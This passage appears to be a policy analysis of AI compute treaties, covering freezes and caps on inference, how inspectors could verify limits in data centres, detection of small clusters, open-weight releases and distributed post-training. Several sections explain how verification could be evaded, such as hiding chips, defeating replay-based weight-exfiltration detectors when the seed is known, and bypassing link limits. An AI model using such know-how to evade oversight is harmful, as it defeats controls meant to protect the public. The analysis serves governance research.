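A freeze would let existing computers keep running but stop anyone from increasing the total computing power that runs AI. Anthropic's prospectus already says that "customer demand exceeds available compute," and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If it would otherwise have tripled again, the world would end a one-year freeze with a third of the capacity it would have had.

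Companies could soften this by moving chips from research to customers. At most 34% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers in the first half of 2026, so giving them all of its compute would roughly triple their supply. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47% in the third quarter. If demand for compute kept growing at that quarterly rate, customers would use up the extra supply in about nine months.

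They would have longer if they got more output from each FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. If that continued, the tripled supply would last about 14 months. But some of the improvement probably came from new chips with faster memory, such as Nvidia's H20. A freeze measured in FLOP/s would let companies replace old chips with these. A freeze on the number of chips, or on buying new ones, would leave less room for improvement.

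These estimates assume that demand for compute follows revenue, but it may not. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold. Companies may therefore be able to keep growing under a freeze for longer than the estimates imply. However, Tom's Hardware suggests that a chip shortage, as well as better efficiency, kept serving costs down. Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's revenue growth closely tracked its computing capacity. Her statement fits the view that capacity limits sales, though rising sales also pay for more capacity.

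A freeze on total capacity would hurt users less if the treaty also banned large training runs, because companies could then use their research chips to serve customers. A freeze on inference alone would prevent that switch.

### Banning one purpose, or switching everything off

A ban on inference for AI research would harm users mainly when inspectors mistook ordinary programming for research. Such mistakes would be expensive, because much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software.

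Developers could lose a great deal even if their current revenue continued. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as centering Anthropic's business plan on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. He also reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A ban that applied to every developer would remove that competitive pressure, so Anthropic would lose much less than if it alone gave up the research.

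Switching off all AI chips would cost the most, because it would end all the economic benefits of running existing models. Barnett describes this as a last resort for states that don't trust the available ways of monitoring chips. Each state would disconnect its chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips had no power.

The damage would go well beyond chatbots. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Other companies run open-weight models, image generators, and models for biology and robotics. Governments could exempt some of these uses, but inspectors would then have to check what the exempt chips were doing, which the shutdown was meant to make unnecessary.

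### Who would bear the cost

A cap on inference would cost developers far more in revenue than it saved them on chips. Anthropic earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. If a cap cut that service by a tenth and prices stayed the same, over six months the company would save about $240 million and lose about $1.6 billion in revenue.

Prices would probably rise under a freeze, because nobody could build new capacity to undercut the companies that already had chips. By May 2026, the price of renting an AI chip had already risen by about 30% that year, when supply was tight but still growing. A freeze might therefore protect the profits of established developers and cloud companies, while users paid more and new companies couldn't get started. Chipmakers would do badly whether or not prices rose, since they could sell only replacements.

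Established companies would still have to deal with their existing contracts. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's agreements for future computing capacity at roughly $800 billion in total. Some of these are conditional or easy to cancel, but Anthropic has promised Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. If a treaty stopped the new chips from running, either Anthropic would pay for capacity it couldn't use or its suppliers would have paid for data centres with no customer. Amazon and Google could lose money on their investments in Anthropic, the chips they rent to it and their resale of Claude.

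Users already feel some effects of limited compute. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes usage limits and blocked third-party tools that developers took as signs of a shortage. A cap on inference would probably lead companies to cut free access first, because it brings in the least money.

Countries that import AI services would have little control over how much access they lost under an inference cap. In a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the United States owned about 75% of the computing power, China about 15%, and all other countries around 10%. A freeze at those levels would stop other countries from building their own capacity and leave them dependent on American and Chinese companies during a shortage. Those companies might serve customers at home first, or their governments might tell them to.

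Capping inference would make an agreement harder to negotiate. China would have little reason to accept a permanent five-to-one disadvantage, but equal quotas at China's level would require the United States to switch off four fifths of its capacity. Scher and colleagues suggest offering smaller states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and sanctioning those that refuse to join. An inference cap would leave the leading powers with less access to offer, so they would have to rely more on sanctions.

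### The cost of acting later

Capping inference becomes more disruptive as people and businesses come to depend on AI. Barnett lists this dependence, which he considers difficult to reverse, among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Investment adds to the problem because companies build data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

AI use and AI companies' purchase commitments both seem to be growing quickly. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as they had a year earlier. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude some equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $266 billion six months later. If a government waited another year, capping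 inference at the same level would probably impose larger losses on more people.

But this doesn't justify a tight cap now, because an early cap would also prevent useful services that nobody has developed yet, and governments would accept that loss before knowing whether inference was dangerous. A ceiling well above current use would do less harm at first and could discourage companies from building more than the treaty would later allow. It would still reduce investment as soon as governments announced it, because investors would expect the limit to bind eventually.

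### When the danger is severe

Commercial losses should not rule out a cap on inference if running AI systems could cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would harm industry and financial markets and mean forgoing useful AI, but they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Barnett also thinks the risks of continuing would probably outweigh the immediate losses from restraint.

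At their third-quarter rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $108 billion a year, or around 0.1% of world output. By this rough calculation, a cap that eliminated all of that revenue would still be worth the money if it reduced the annual chance of losing a year's world output by more than 0.1 percentage points, even without counting deaths. Users might lose several times as much as the companies, but a severe enough danger would justify that loss too.

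The calculation assumes a cap would reduce the danger, but a frontier model can run on a few chips. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, it could still do so under any cap loose enough to keep ordinary services running. Banning that model would give more protection and leave customers free to use other models. Limiting the quantity of inference makes more sense against dangers that grow with the number of copies running, such as automated AI research, though an enforceable ban on using AI for that purpose would still burden the public less.

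Cost also affects how much protection a treaty provides, however serious the danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist, and a more expensive treaty would require more political will. If a major AI power refused to join or later withdrew, it could keep running the systems that the others had given up. Leaving inference on existing models unrestricted, as Barnett prefers while none of them is too dangerous to run, would make restraint less expensive and politically easier.

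## Can post-training and inference limits be checked in declared data centres?

Governments will accept a limit only if they can check that their rivals are complying with it. The best place to check is a declared data centre, where inspectors can count the chips and install cameras. Even there, checking is hard because training and inference consist of the same basic arithmetic, and the operator may be a government that wants to mislead the inspectors.

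In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each checking method would take to get ready. The table applies their estimates to four possible scopes.

| Scope | What inspectors must establish | Main evidence | Estimated time until ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | No pretraining run exceeds the limit, and no large post-training run is really pretraining | Records of chip use; reruns of samples | Records: under 1 year. Reruns: 1–5 years |
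| Whole training | All the training of a model, including rollouts, stays below the limit | Records and reruns; limits on links between chips | Link limits: under 2 years |
| Inference by amount | A facility's computing speed stays below the cap | Chip counts and cameras | Under 1 year |
| Inference by purpose | Nobody uses the chips for banned work, such as AI research | Screening of requests; models trained to refuse banned work | Models that refuse: 1–100 years |

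These estimates are two years old, but a method is closer to use only if someone has worked on it since.

### Rerunning samples of declared work

To make reruns possible, an operator has to keep a detailed record of each training run, including the data, the settings, the random seeds and copies of the weights saved at intervals. Inspectors pick some of the intervals, repeat the training from the saved weights and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. This takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. If 5% of the intervals are falsely recorded, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95^60). If only 1% are, the same chance takes about 300 checks.

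A rerun confirms that the declared work took place, but the chips may have done other work as well. Inspectors therefore also need to add up the chip time they have verified, subtract it from the total available, and check that too little remains for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

The lower the limit, the more of a data centre's work inspectors must account for. A facility with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs about 10^25 FLOP a month. Inspectors must account for more than 90% of that work to rule out a secret run of 10^24 FLOP, and more than 99% to rule out a secret post-training run of 10^23 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft.

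Even honest records may not be accurate to within 1%. Scher and Thiergart note that a training run declared at 10^25 FLOP might involve 1.5 × 10^25, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. The gap is even larger for inference if inspectors compare the records with the chips' peak speed, because chips usually generate text at a small fraction of that speed. Inspectors could narrow both gaps by timing the declared job on the same kind of chips, but getting within 1% would still be difficult.

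### Limits on the links between chips

A treaty could avoid much of this accounting by making large training runs impractical. It could allow fast links within each group of chips but only very slow links between groups. In a large training run, groups process different data and must constantly combine their weight updates, whereas groups that answer users' questions only need to receive and send text. Inspectors could confirm the link speeds by examining the network equipment and watching it on camera, without seeing any code.

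Scher and Thiergart work through an example based on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, using groups of 128 H100s:

| Traffic in or out of one group | Speed needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes per second |
| Training with methods that reduce communication 10,000-fold | 13.1 megabytes per second |
| Text inference | 85 kilobytes per second |
| Suggested limit | 125 kilobytes per second |

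The training figure is based on sending about 810 gigabytes of updates every 6.2 seconds. The suggested limit would slow even the communication-saving methods about 100-fold without affecting text inference. But it would obstruct images and video, and loading the Llama model would take about 75 days, so operators would need short periods of faster connection. Scher and Thiergart offer the figures as an illustration and expect that negotiators would have to revise them as distributed training methods improve.

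Link limits are less effective when weight updates make up only a small part of a run. Scher and Thiergart say this could happen in future with synthetic data. If developers used most of their training compute to generate text for models to learn from, link limits would not prevent that work, because it is inference. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, since rollouts are also inference. In the earlier example where the trainer used one rollout in ten, slow links would directly obstruct only the 23% of compute spent on learning.

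Link limits would still slow some kinds of reinforcement learning, because the chips that generate rollouts need new weights as the model improves. The example model's weights take up 60 gigabytes, which would take more than five days to send at the suggested limit. The limits would slow synthetic data generation much less, since the model that writes the data doesn't have to change.

Link limits are better suited to preventing very large pretraining runs than to enforcing a low limit on post-training, because a single group of chips could reach a low threshold on its own. If MIRI's calculation for 16 chips is applied to a group of 128 H100s, the group could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 91 days at full speed, and 10^23 FLOP in nine. A treaty with thresholds this low would need smaller groups, which run large models less efficiently.

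### Proving that a facility runs only approved models

Replaying samples of a facility's output is the most practical way so far to check that chips run only approved models, as Barnett suggests. The facility logs every prompt and answer, and the random seed that determined the software's random choices. Inspectors run some of the logged text through their own copy of the approved model and check whether it would have chosen the same tokens. Because the text already exists, the model can process it all at once, often three to five times faster than generating it.

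Even honest copies don't always agree, because chips round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, although it was set to choose the most likely token every time. In their own experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched when both copies used the same seed. They scored the remaining differences with this formula:

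score = (L₁ + T × g₁) − (L₂ + T × g₂)

Token 1 is the one the inspectors' copy chooses, and token 2 is the one the facility served. L is the model's rating of a token, g is a random number determined by the seed, and T controls how much randomness affects the choice. The score is zero if the tokens match, small if rounding changed a close choice, and large if the served token was implausible. Inspectors average the scores over many tokens.

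Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They measured how well the method separated honest from altered output by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, with false alarms held to 1%. The method detected 4-bit compression of a model with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, to the precision of the model's working memory, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Another version of the test, which compares compressed readings from inside the model, needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. When the team pooled honest results from different chips, the standard test could not reliably detect the smallest changes in one of the models.

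All of these experiments changed how a model ran instead of substituting another model. A completely different model would probably be easier to detect than a compressed copy of the approved one. A copy with a little extra training might be harder to detect, and inspectors would need to detect such copies to enforce a post-training limit.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, built a similar system to stop intruders from smuggling a model's weights out in its answers. An isolated server replays a random sample of the logged traffic. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the system cut the information an intruder could hide to under 0.5% of the normal amount. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, but the main text gives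 0.01%. If the rate applies to individual tokens, a million legitimate tokens would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at 1% and about 100 at 0.01%.

A later test suggests that false alarms are a serious problem. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, turned Rinberg and colleagues' rule into an alarm that went off at the first dangerous-looking token. On each of the four models they tested, it went off within 250 responses for at least 98% of streams with no exfiltration. Their own method, which combines weak evidence from many responses, raised no false alarms in the test. It limits the chance of ever raising one to 1%, provided the prompts, model and software stay like those used for calibration.

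The new method always caught an attacker who didn't know the random seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses. When the attacker knew the seed, at the highest leak rate tested, the method caught every attack on two models, 1.7% on a third and none on the fourth. A government running its own data centre would know the seeds, so the results for an attacker who knows the seed are more relevant to a treaty.

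Rinberg and colleagues also assume complete, tamper-proof logs, a trustworthy verification server, secret random sampling and no hidden channels out of the facility. These assumptions are reasonable for a company protecting itself from an intruder. Under a treaty, the company or its government is the suspect, so inspectors would have to control the logging equipment. They would also have to account for chip time the logs don't cover, because replaying logged answers can't reveal unlogged work.

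Cryptographic proofs could let inspectors work without a copy of the weights, but the proofs are still far too slow for routine use. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a test on Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, in which a single inference and its proof took about 13.9 hours. The proof covered five randomly sampled parts out of 163 and took 46 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Most of the 13.9 hours went on running the model in a special form that the proof requires, and making the proof took only about 21 minutes. Faster versions therefore seem possible, but a service with millions of users would need an enormous improvement.

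### Why purpose is harder to check than volume

Inspectors can calculate an upper bound on the volume of inference from the number of chips and their maximum speed. The bound holds whatever the chips are doing. If the bound is too high, the operator can switch off some of the chips, and inspectors can confirm that those chips have no power.

The purpose of a computation leaves no comparable physical trace. Scher and Thiergart point out that a model answering questions about sport would look much the same from outside as one answering questions about cybersecurity. Power and network readings might help distinguish training from inference, although a capable state could probably disguise the difference at an acceptable cost. Someone has to examine the requests to judge what the work is for.

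Software could screen requests first, but if a facility handles 100 million requests a day and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, inspectors would still have about 100,000 harmless requests to review each day. In a replay test, inspectors can pool weak evidence from thousands of tokens because the facility is supposed to run the same model throughout. But banned research might make up only a few of the requests, so averaging over all of them would hide it.

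Another option is to train models to refuse work that breaks the agreement. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this could take from 1 to 100 years, with a question mark after the 100. Treaty rules may change after a model has learned them, and inspectors would need evidence that the developer hadn't built in exceptions.

### What inspectors can't be allowed to see

The most informative checks require access to the information operators most want to protect. Reruns use a developer's weights, code and training data. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments may one day guard such information as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. Replaying answers requires the model's weights and a sample of users' conversations, which may contain medical details, business plans or military information. Inspectors can download the weights of open models but would need the developer's cooperation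 for closed ones.

One solution is to check the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and that reports only whether the work was genuine. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", because each side must believe that the other hasn't tampered with the chips or software. The supervised access in MIRI's draft treaty needs less new technology but much more political trust.

Temporary access is a possible compromise. Inspectors review the code while a facility runs an approved model on harmless data, and record its power use and network traffic. Afterwards they monitor only power use and traffic, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changes. Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready in under two years. In earlier experiments, classifiers identified the type of work from such readings, but nobody was trying to deceive them. Inspectors who had seen the code might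 also have to live on site for a time and limit their contact with home.

Chip counts and link limits reveal much less, which is a considerable advantage in a treaty between rivals that would otherwise have to show each other how their best models work.

### What is feasible now

Views on whether these limits can be checked depend partly on who might cheat. A study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre considers companies that report to a regulator. It discusses comparing estimates based on hardware with estimates based on the model's size and data, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. Cloud providers could potentially confirm a customer's compute use without seeing its secrets, and none of these measures needs much new technology.

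Baker and colleagues (2025) propose checks that would have to work between states. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the proposal combines inspectors, cameras and surprise visits with monitoring devices on or beside the chips, proofs of training and reruns of declared work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could introduce chip counts and records of use within a year, but that reruns would take up to five years and secure monitoring hardware two to five. So the European Union can start checking companies' figures now, whereas a treaty between rivals would have to begin with physical inspection and add the more detailed checks later.

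Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic. They argue that existing proposals are technically sufficient to prevent violations in monitored facilities. But their argument relies on switching chips off whenever other checks leave doubt. This would enforce a limit of any scope, though it would also stop permitted work.

### Ranking the four scopes

From easiest to hardest to check in a declared data centre, the four scopes rank as follows:

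1. Inference by amount is easiest if the treaty caps a facility's total computing speed, because inspectors only have to count chips and confirm which ones are on. A cap on inference alone would be much harder to check, since inspectors would have to separate inference from training.
2. Whole training comes next. If all large training runs are illegal, inspectors can require slow links almost everywhere and save reruns for the few facilities with permission to train. Rollouts and synthetic data are the weak point, because inspectors could miss much of the inference that produces them.
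3. Pretraining only is harder to check now that developers do so much post-training. Facilities would need fast links for large, legal post-training runs, and inspectors would have to examine the data and code of each run to make sure it wasn't pretraining. A mistake could let through a pretraining run of any size. When post-training took about 1% of the compute, there was far less legal work to sort through, and this scope would probably have ranked above whole training.
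4. Inference by purpose is hardest, because it requires access to private requests and a judgement about what they are for. Proof that a facility runs only approved models is the most promising substitute, but it would control which models people can use and not what they use them for.

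## Can inference outside large data centres be found and limited?

Inspectors can check a data centre only if they know it exists. A site that trains frontier models is hard to hide, but as Barnett points out, the finished model can run on only a few chips. Enforcing an inference limit would therefore require finding small sites that inspectors could mostly ignore when enforcing a training limit.

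### Thousands of chips to train, a few to run

Training needs so many chips because it involves so much arithmetic. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) estimates that training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, in 60 days would take about 18,500 H100s. The training software keeps about 16 bytes in memory per parameter, or 6.5 terabytes, which 81 H100s could hold. But those 81 chips would take more than 37 years to finish the training.

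Running a model mainly requires enough memory for its weights. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is one of the largest open-weight models of late 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives the file sizes of three versions, which store the weights at different levels of precision. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

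| Version of Ergo | Size of the weights | H100s needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 626 gigabytes | 8 |
| 8-bit | 1.17 terabytes | 15 |
| 16-bit | 2.22 terabytes | 28 |

The model also needs some memory for the text it is processing. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, so the 8-bit version leaves about 110 gigabytes for this. Each token takes about 1.1 × 10^11 FLOP (2 × 55 billion), so 16 chips running at 10% of their peak speed could generate about 14,500 tokens a second across many requests, or about 1.3 billion a day.

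A personal computer can't hold Ergo, but it can run a smaller model. At 4 bits per weight, the 30-billion-parameter example model takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. If the card reads its memory at one terabyte per second, it can generate up to about 65 tokens a second for one user, or nearly six million a day.

### Large clouds

According to Barnett, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, though he doesn't give their share. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's counts, which show 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, only 15% of them in facilities that Epoch AI has identified. Both claims can be true, because Epoch AI catalogued only sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources such as permits and satellite images. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that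 own them, and a government could require those companies to disclose where their chips are.

How much a cloud provider knows about a customer's work depends on what the customer rents. Businesses can use the AI model Ergo through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, or download the weights and run it themselves. On Bedrock, Amazon operates the model, so it could screen requests. A customer who rents only the chips can install any model. The provider then knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, but it doesn't need to see the model or the prompts to provide the service.

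Billing records would therefore be a reasonable basis for limiting the amount of inference, but a poor one for limiting what it is used for. Even to limit the amount, authorities would have to combine records from different providers, since a customer could split its work among them. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten survey would require compute providers to check who their customers are.

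Limits are still easier to enforce on rented cloud computing than on privately owned chips. Barnett recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent instead, which would keep the hardware in a few large sites. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest moving the chips from some small clusters into larger data centres, where their owners could keep using them remotely.

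### Small clusters

A data centre becomes harder to distinguish from other buildings as it gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how its outward signs change:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide at or above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
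| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | No separate estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the chips fit in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The evidence for that boundary is thin, coming from a single study in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it. They acknowledge this and add that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. AI chips are also hard to identify from electricity records. They draw steady power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and cold stores, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips.

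A determined government could hide more. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operator conceals them. They expect further tracing to leave around a million chips without a known owner, which roughly limits the size of any hidden cluster. Barnett also warns that states might stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect, or refuse to let inspectors count those in military data centres.

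MIRI's limit on undeclared clusters, 16 H100-equivalents, is far below the size that satellites can detect. It also caps each cluster's memory at 1,280 gigabytes. Scher and colleagues chose this size partly because very few individuals own so much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and partly to make illegal training impractical. They calculate that 16 H100s running at a realistic speed would take about a week to reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24.

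The paper casts doubt on whether anyone could enforce this limit reliably. It describes clusters of 100,000 chips as easy to find and those of 10,000 as probably easy too, but detection as uncertain at 1,000 and likely to be difficult below 100. In its separate post on thresholds, MIRI says that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Such a cluster would draw roughly 16 kilowatts, less than a typical fast charger for electric cars.

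How easily hidden chips can be found depends largely on who is hiding them. If a company hides 500 chips from a government that wants to find them, the government can search sales records, question the technicians who install such equipment and reward whistleblowers. If the government is hiding them, other countries have to rely mainly on intelligence and inspections of suspected sites. Tracking new chips from the factory would at least stop the hidden stock from growing, but an existing stock of even a million untraced chips would be enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16.

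MIRI's limit would also do little to restrict inference, even with perfect enforcement. Someone could run the 8-bit version of Ergo on sixteen H100s without declaring them. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, but eight H100s would still have just enough memory for the 4-bit version. Their draft deliberately allows people to run existing models. To control such models, a treaty would need a much lower limit and a way to find much smaller clusters.

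### Personal computers

Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, and so do most proposals for tracking chips. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that monitoring consumer computers is possible, and they consider it morally undesirable. The risk from these devices therefore depends mainly on how far the models they can run lag behind the frontier.

The best current figures for how far open models lag behind closed ones cover open models of all sizes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete, and cites an Epoch AI estimate of four months, based on a general index of capability. But the leading open models include some with around a trillion parameters, which don't fit on a personal computer. Models that do fit must lag by more than four months, though neither figure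 shows how much more.

By a rough calculation, models that run on a personal computer are about one to two and a half years behind the frontier. This assumes that a model small enough for a personal computer takes a tenth of the training compute of the best open model. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, such a model would match today's best open model in seven months to two years. Adding the four-month lag of open models gives the total. Small models might catch up faster by training on the outputs of larger ones, or they might never match them on tasks that need a lot of stored knowledge.

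With a lag of this length, governments don't need to monitor home computers as long as frontier models are safe to run. If a frontier model became too dangerous to run, governments would have perhaps a year or two before people could run something similar at home. A treaty that slowed training and research would lengthen that period.

### Why released weights can't be recalled

Open-weight releases put large models outside any provider's control. In October 2026, the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, on the website Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Ergo followed five weeks later.

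The weights are ordinary files. The 8-bit version of Ergo fits on a consumer hard drive and takes about 26 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection. If Amazon withdrew it, anyone who already had a copy could still run it offline and pass it on. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to contain weights that a developer had shared with only a small group, although they would struggle to prove that nobody had made further copies. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, he considers it effectively impossible to stop its use if it can run on an unmonitored cluster.

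Safeguards and licences don't solve this. According to a Russian news report, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), Mistral warned users that the protections on its own service don't automatically apply when they host the model themselves. Large 4 refuses 96.6% of harmful requests in Mistral's tests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it. Ergo's licence restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, according to ABC Money, but Amazon would have to go to court to enforce that, and could do so only against users it could identify.

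Governments have more influence before a model is released, but they have been reluctant to use it. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. By December, the government was considering restrictions on American businesses' use of Chinese open models. Those rules might change what large companies install, but they wouldn't remove existing copies.

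### Post-training on distant machines

MIRI's proposed ban on large post-training runs is meant to stop people from making released models much more capable. It would be easier to enforce if post-training needed a large cluster in one place, as frontier pretraining normally does.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always need a large data centre. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained on machines provided by contributors around the world. Reinforcement learning suits this arrangement because many of the machines only generate rollouts, so they need new weights from the trainer but don't have to exchange data with each other.

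Sending those weights used to be a serious bottleneck. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, cite an earlier run in which each update of a 32-billion-parameter model took 14 minutes on average. They found that about 99% of the weights the machines use don't change from one training step to the next. Reinforcement learning adjusts weights by very small amounts, and the machines use rounded copies, so rounding removes most of the adjustments. In a test over the public internet, they sent only the weights that had changed, which reduced traffic more than 100-fold while still giving every machine exactly the right weights.

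Miahi and Belilovsky measured this on models with up to 7 billion parameters. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar saving for a 30-billion-parameter model, so the effect isn't limited to very small models. The saving also weakens the case for slow links as a safeguard in declared data centres. At the link speed Scher and Thiergart suggested, a hundredfold saving would cut the time to update the example model from more than five days to about 80 minutes.

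*RollArt* (2025) finds that sending weights to distant sites over slow connections still lengthens training, although developers can avoid much of the delay by generating rollouts while updating the model. Each site that generates rollouts also needs enough memory for the whole model, so a gaming computer could help to train a 30-billion-parameter model but not Ergo. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, judges reinforcement learning easier to distribute than pretraining, and recommends countering evasion with chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and memory limits on unregistered clusters.

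A more basic problem with a low limit on post-training is that a developer might not need to distribute the work. MIRI thinks inspectors might notice 16 H100s running for the two years they would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, but the same chips would reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training in 73 days. The size limit on undeclared clusters therefore helps enforce the ban on large training runs much more than the ban on large post-training runs.

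A high limit would be much harder to evade. Ord estimated that Grok 4's post-training used about 10^26 FLOP, which would take a single cluster of 16 chips 200 years. A developer could get there faster by combining hundreds of clusters, but it would have to buy thousands of chips without attracting attention, and none of these experiments shows that the method works at that scale. Developers can disperse post-training, but very large runs would probably still be traceable through purchases and staff.

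### Do dangerous amounts of inference need a large cluster?

Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference, running it that much may be feasible only on large clusters, which his training regime would monitor anyway. Inspectors would then not need to check personal computers and small companies, so the difficulty of finding them would matter much less.

The argument is weak for harms that take only one successful run. AISI gave agents up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its simulated attack on a company network. Sixteen H100s running Ergo could generate that many in about two hours if they worked on many attempts at once. A single agent has to finish each step before starting the next, so it would need about three days at the 400 tokens a second that Ergo reaches on Amazon's service. Neither wait would much hinder a patient attacker, so a cap on large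 clusters won't prevent such an attack if a model can carry it out at all.

Barnett's point is stronger for automated AI research, where the danger grows with the number of agents. If the model has a trillion active parameters, as assumed earlier, the agents on Anthropic's busiest internal platform would need about 30,000 H100s running at 10% of their peak speed. Satellite images would probably reveal a cluster of that size. But if a model with Ergo's 55 billion active parameters could do the same work, it would need only about 1,650 H100s, which might well go undetected by satellite.

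Nobody knows yet how large a model that work requires, or how much a smaller number of agents could achieve. Evaluators could learn more by matching their tests to the size of a cluster. They could give the best open model as many tokens as 16 chips can generate in a month, about 38 billion for Ergo, then repeat the test with the output of 1,000 and 10,000 chips. AISI's tests allowed far fewer tokens than even the 16-chip test would.

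If results on dangerous tasks stopped improving within the smallest compute budget, a cap on large clusters would do little to reduce the danger, and the treaty would have to prevent such models from being trained or released. If models became dangerous only with the compute of 10,000 chips or more, governments could safely exempt small users and concentrate on sites they can find. The hardest case would be models that become dangerous at around 1,000 chips, because clusters of that size are expensive enough to be rare but may be too small to detect.

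Evaluators would have to repeat these tests as AI becomes more efficient. If the compute needed per agent fell threefold each year, work that takes 30,000 chips today would take about 1,100 after three years. An exemption that was safe when governments signed the treaty could then cover a dangerous amount of inference.

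## What do arms treaties show about limiting production rather than use?

Training large models requires clusters that inspectors can find, but people can run the finished models almost anywhere. Diplomats have faced a similar choice with weapons and industrial chemicals, since a treaty can restrict their development, production, storage or use. Bans on use alone left countries with the weapons they needed to break them. Limits on production addressed the danger earlier, but had to allow for civilian industry and existing stocks.

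### The ban on using poison gas

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but lets countries develop, make and store them. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, traces this narrow scope partly to the industrial uses of many poison gases. In 1920, military advisers to the League of Nations argued that limits on peacetime production would not prevent wartime use, and that banning laboratory research was out of the question. A subcommittee at the Washington Naval Conference concluded in 1922 that growing civilian demand made restricting manufacture impossible, though a few members thought laws could limit the quantities.

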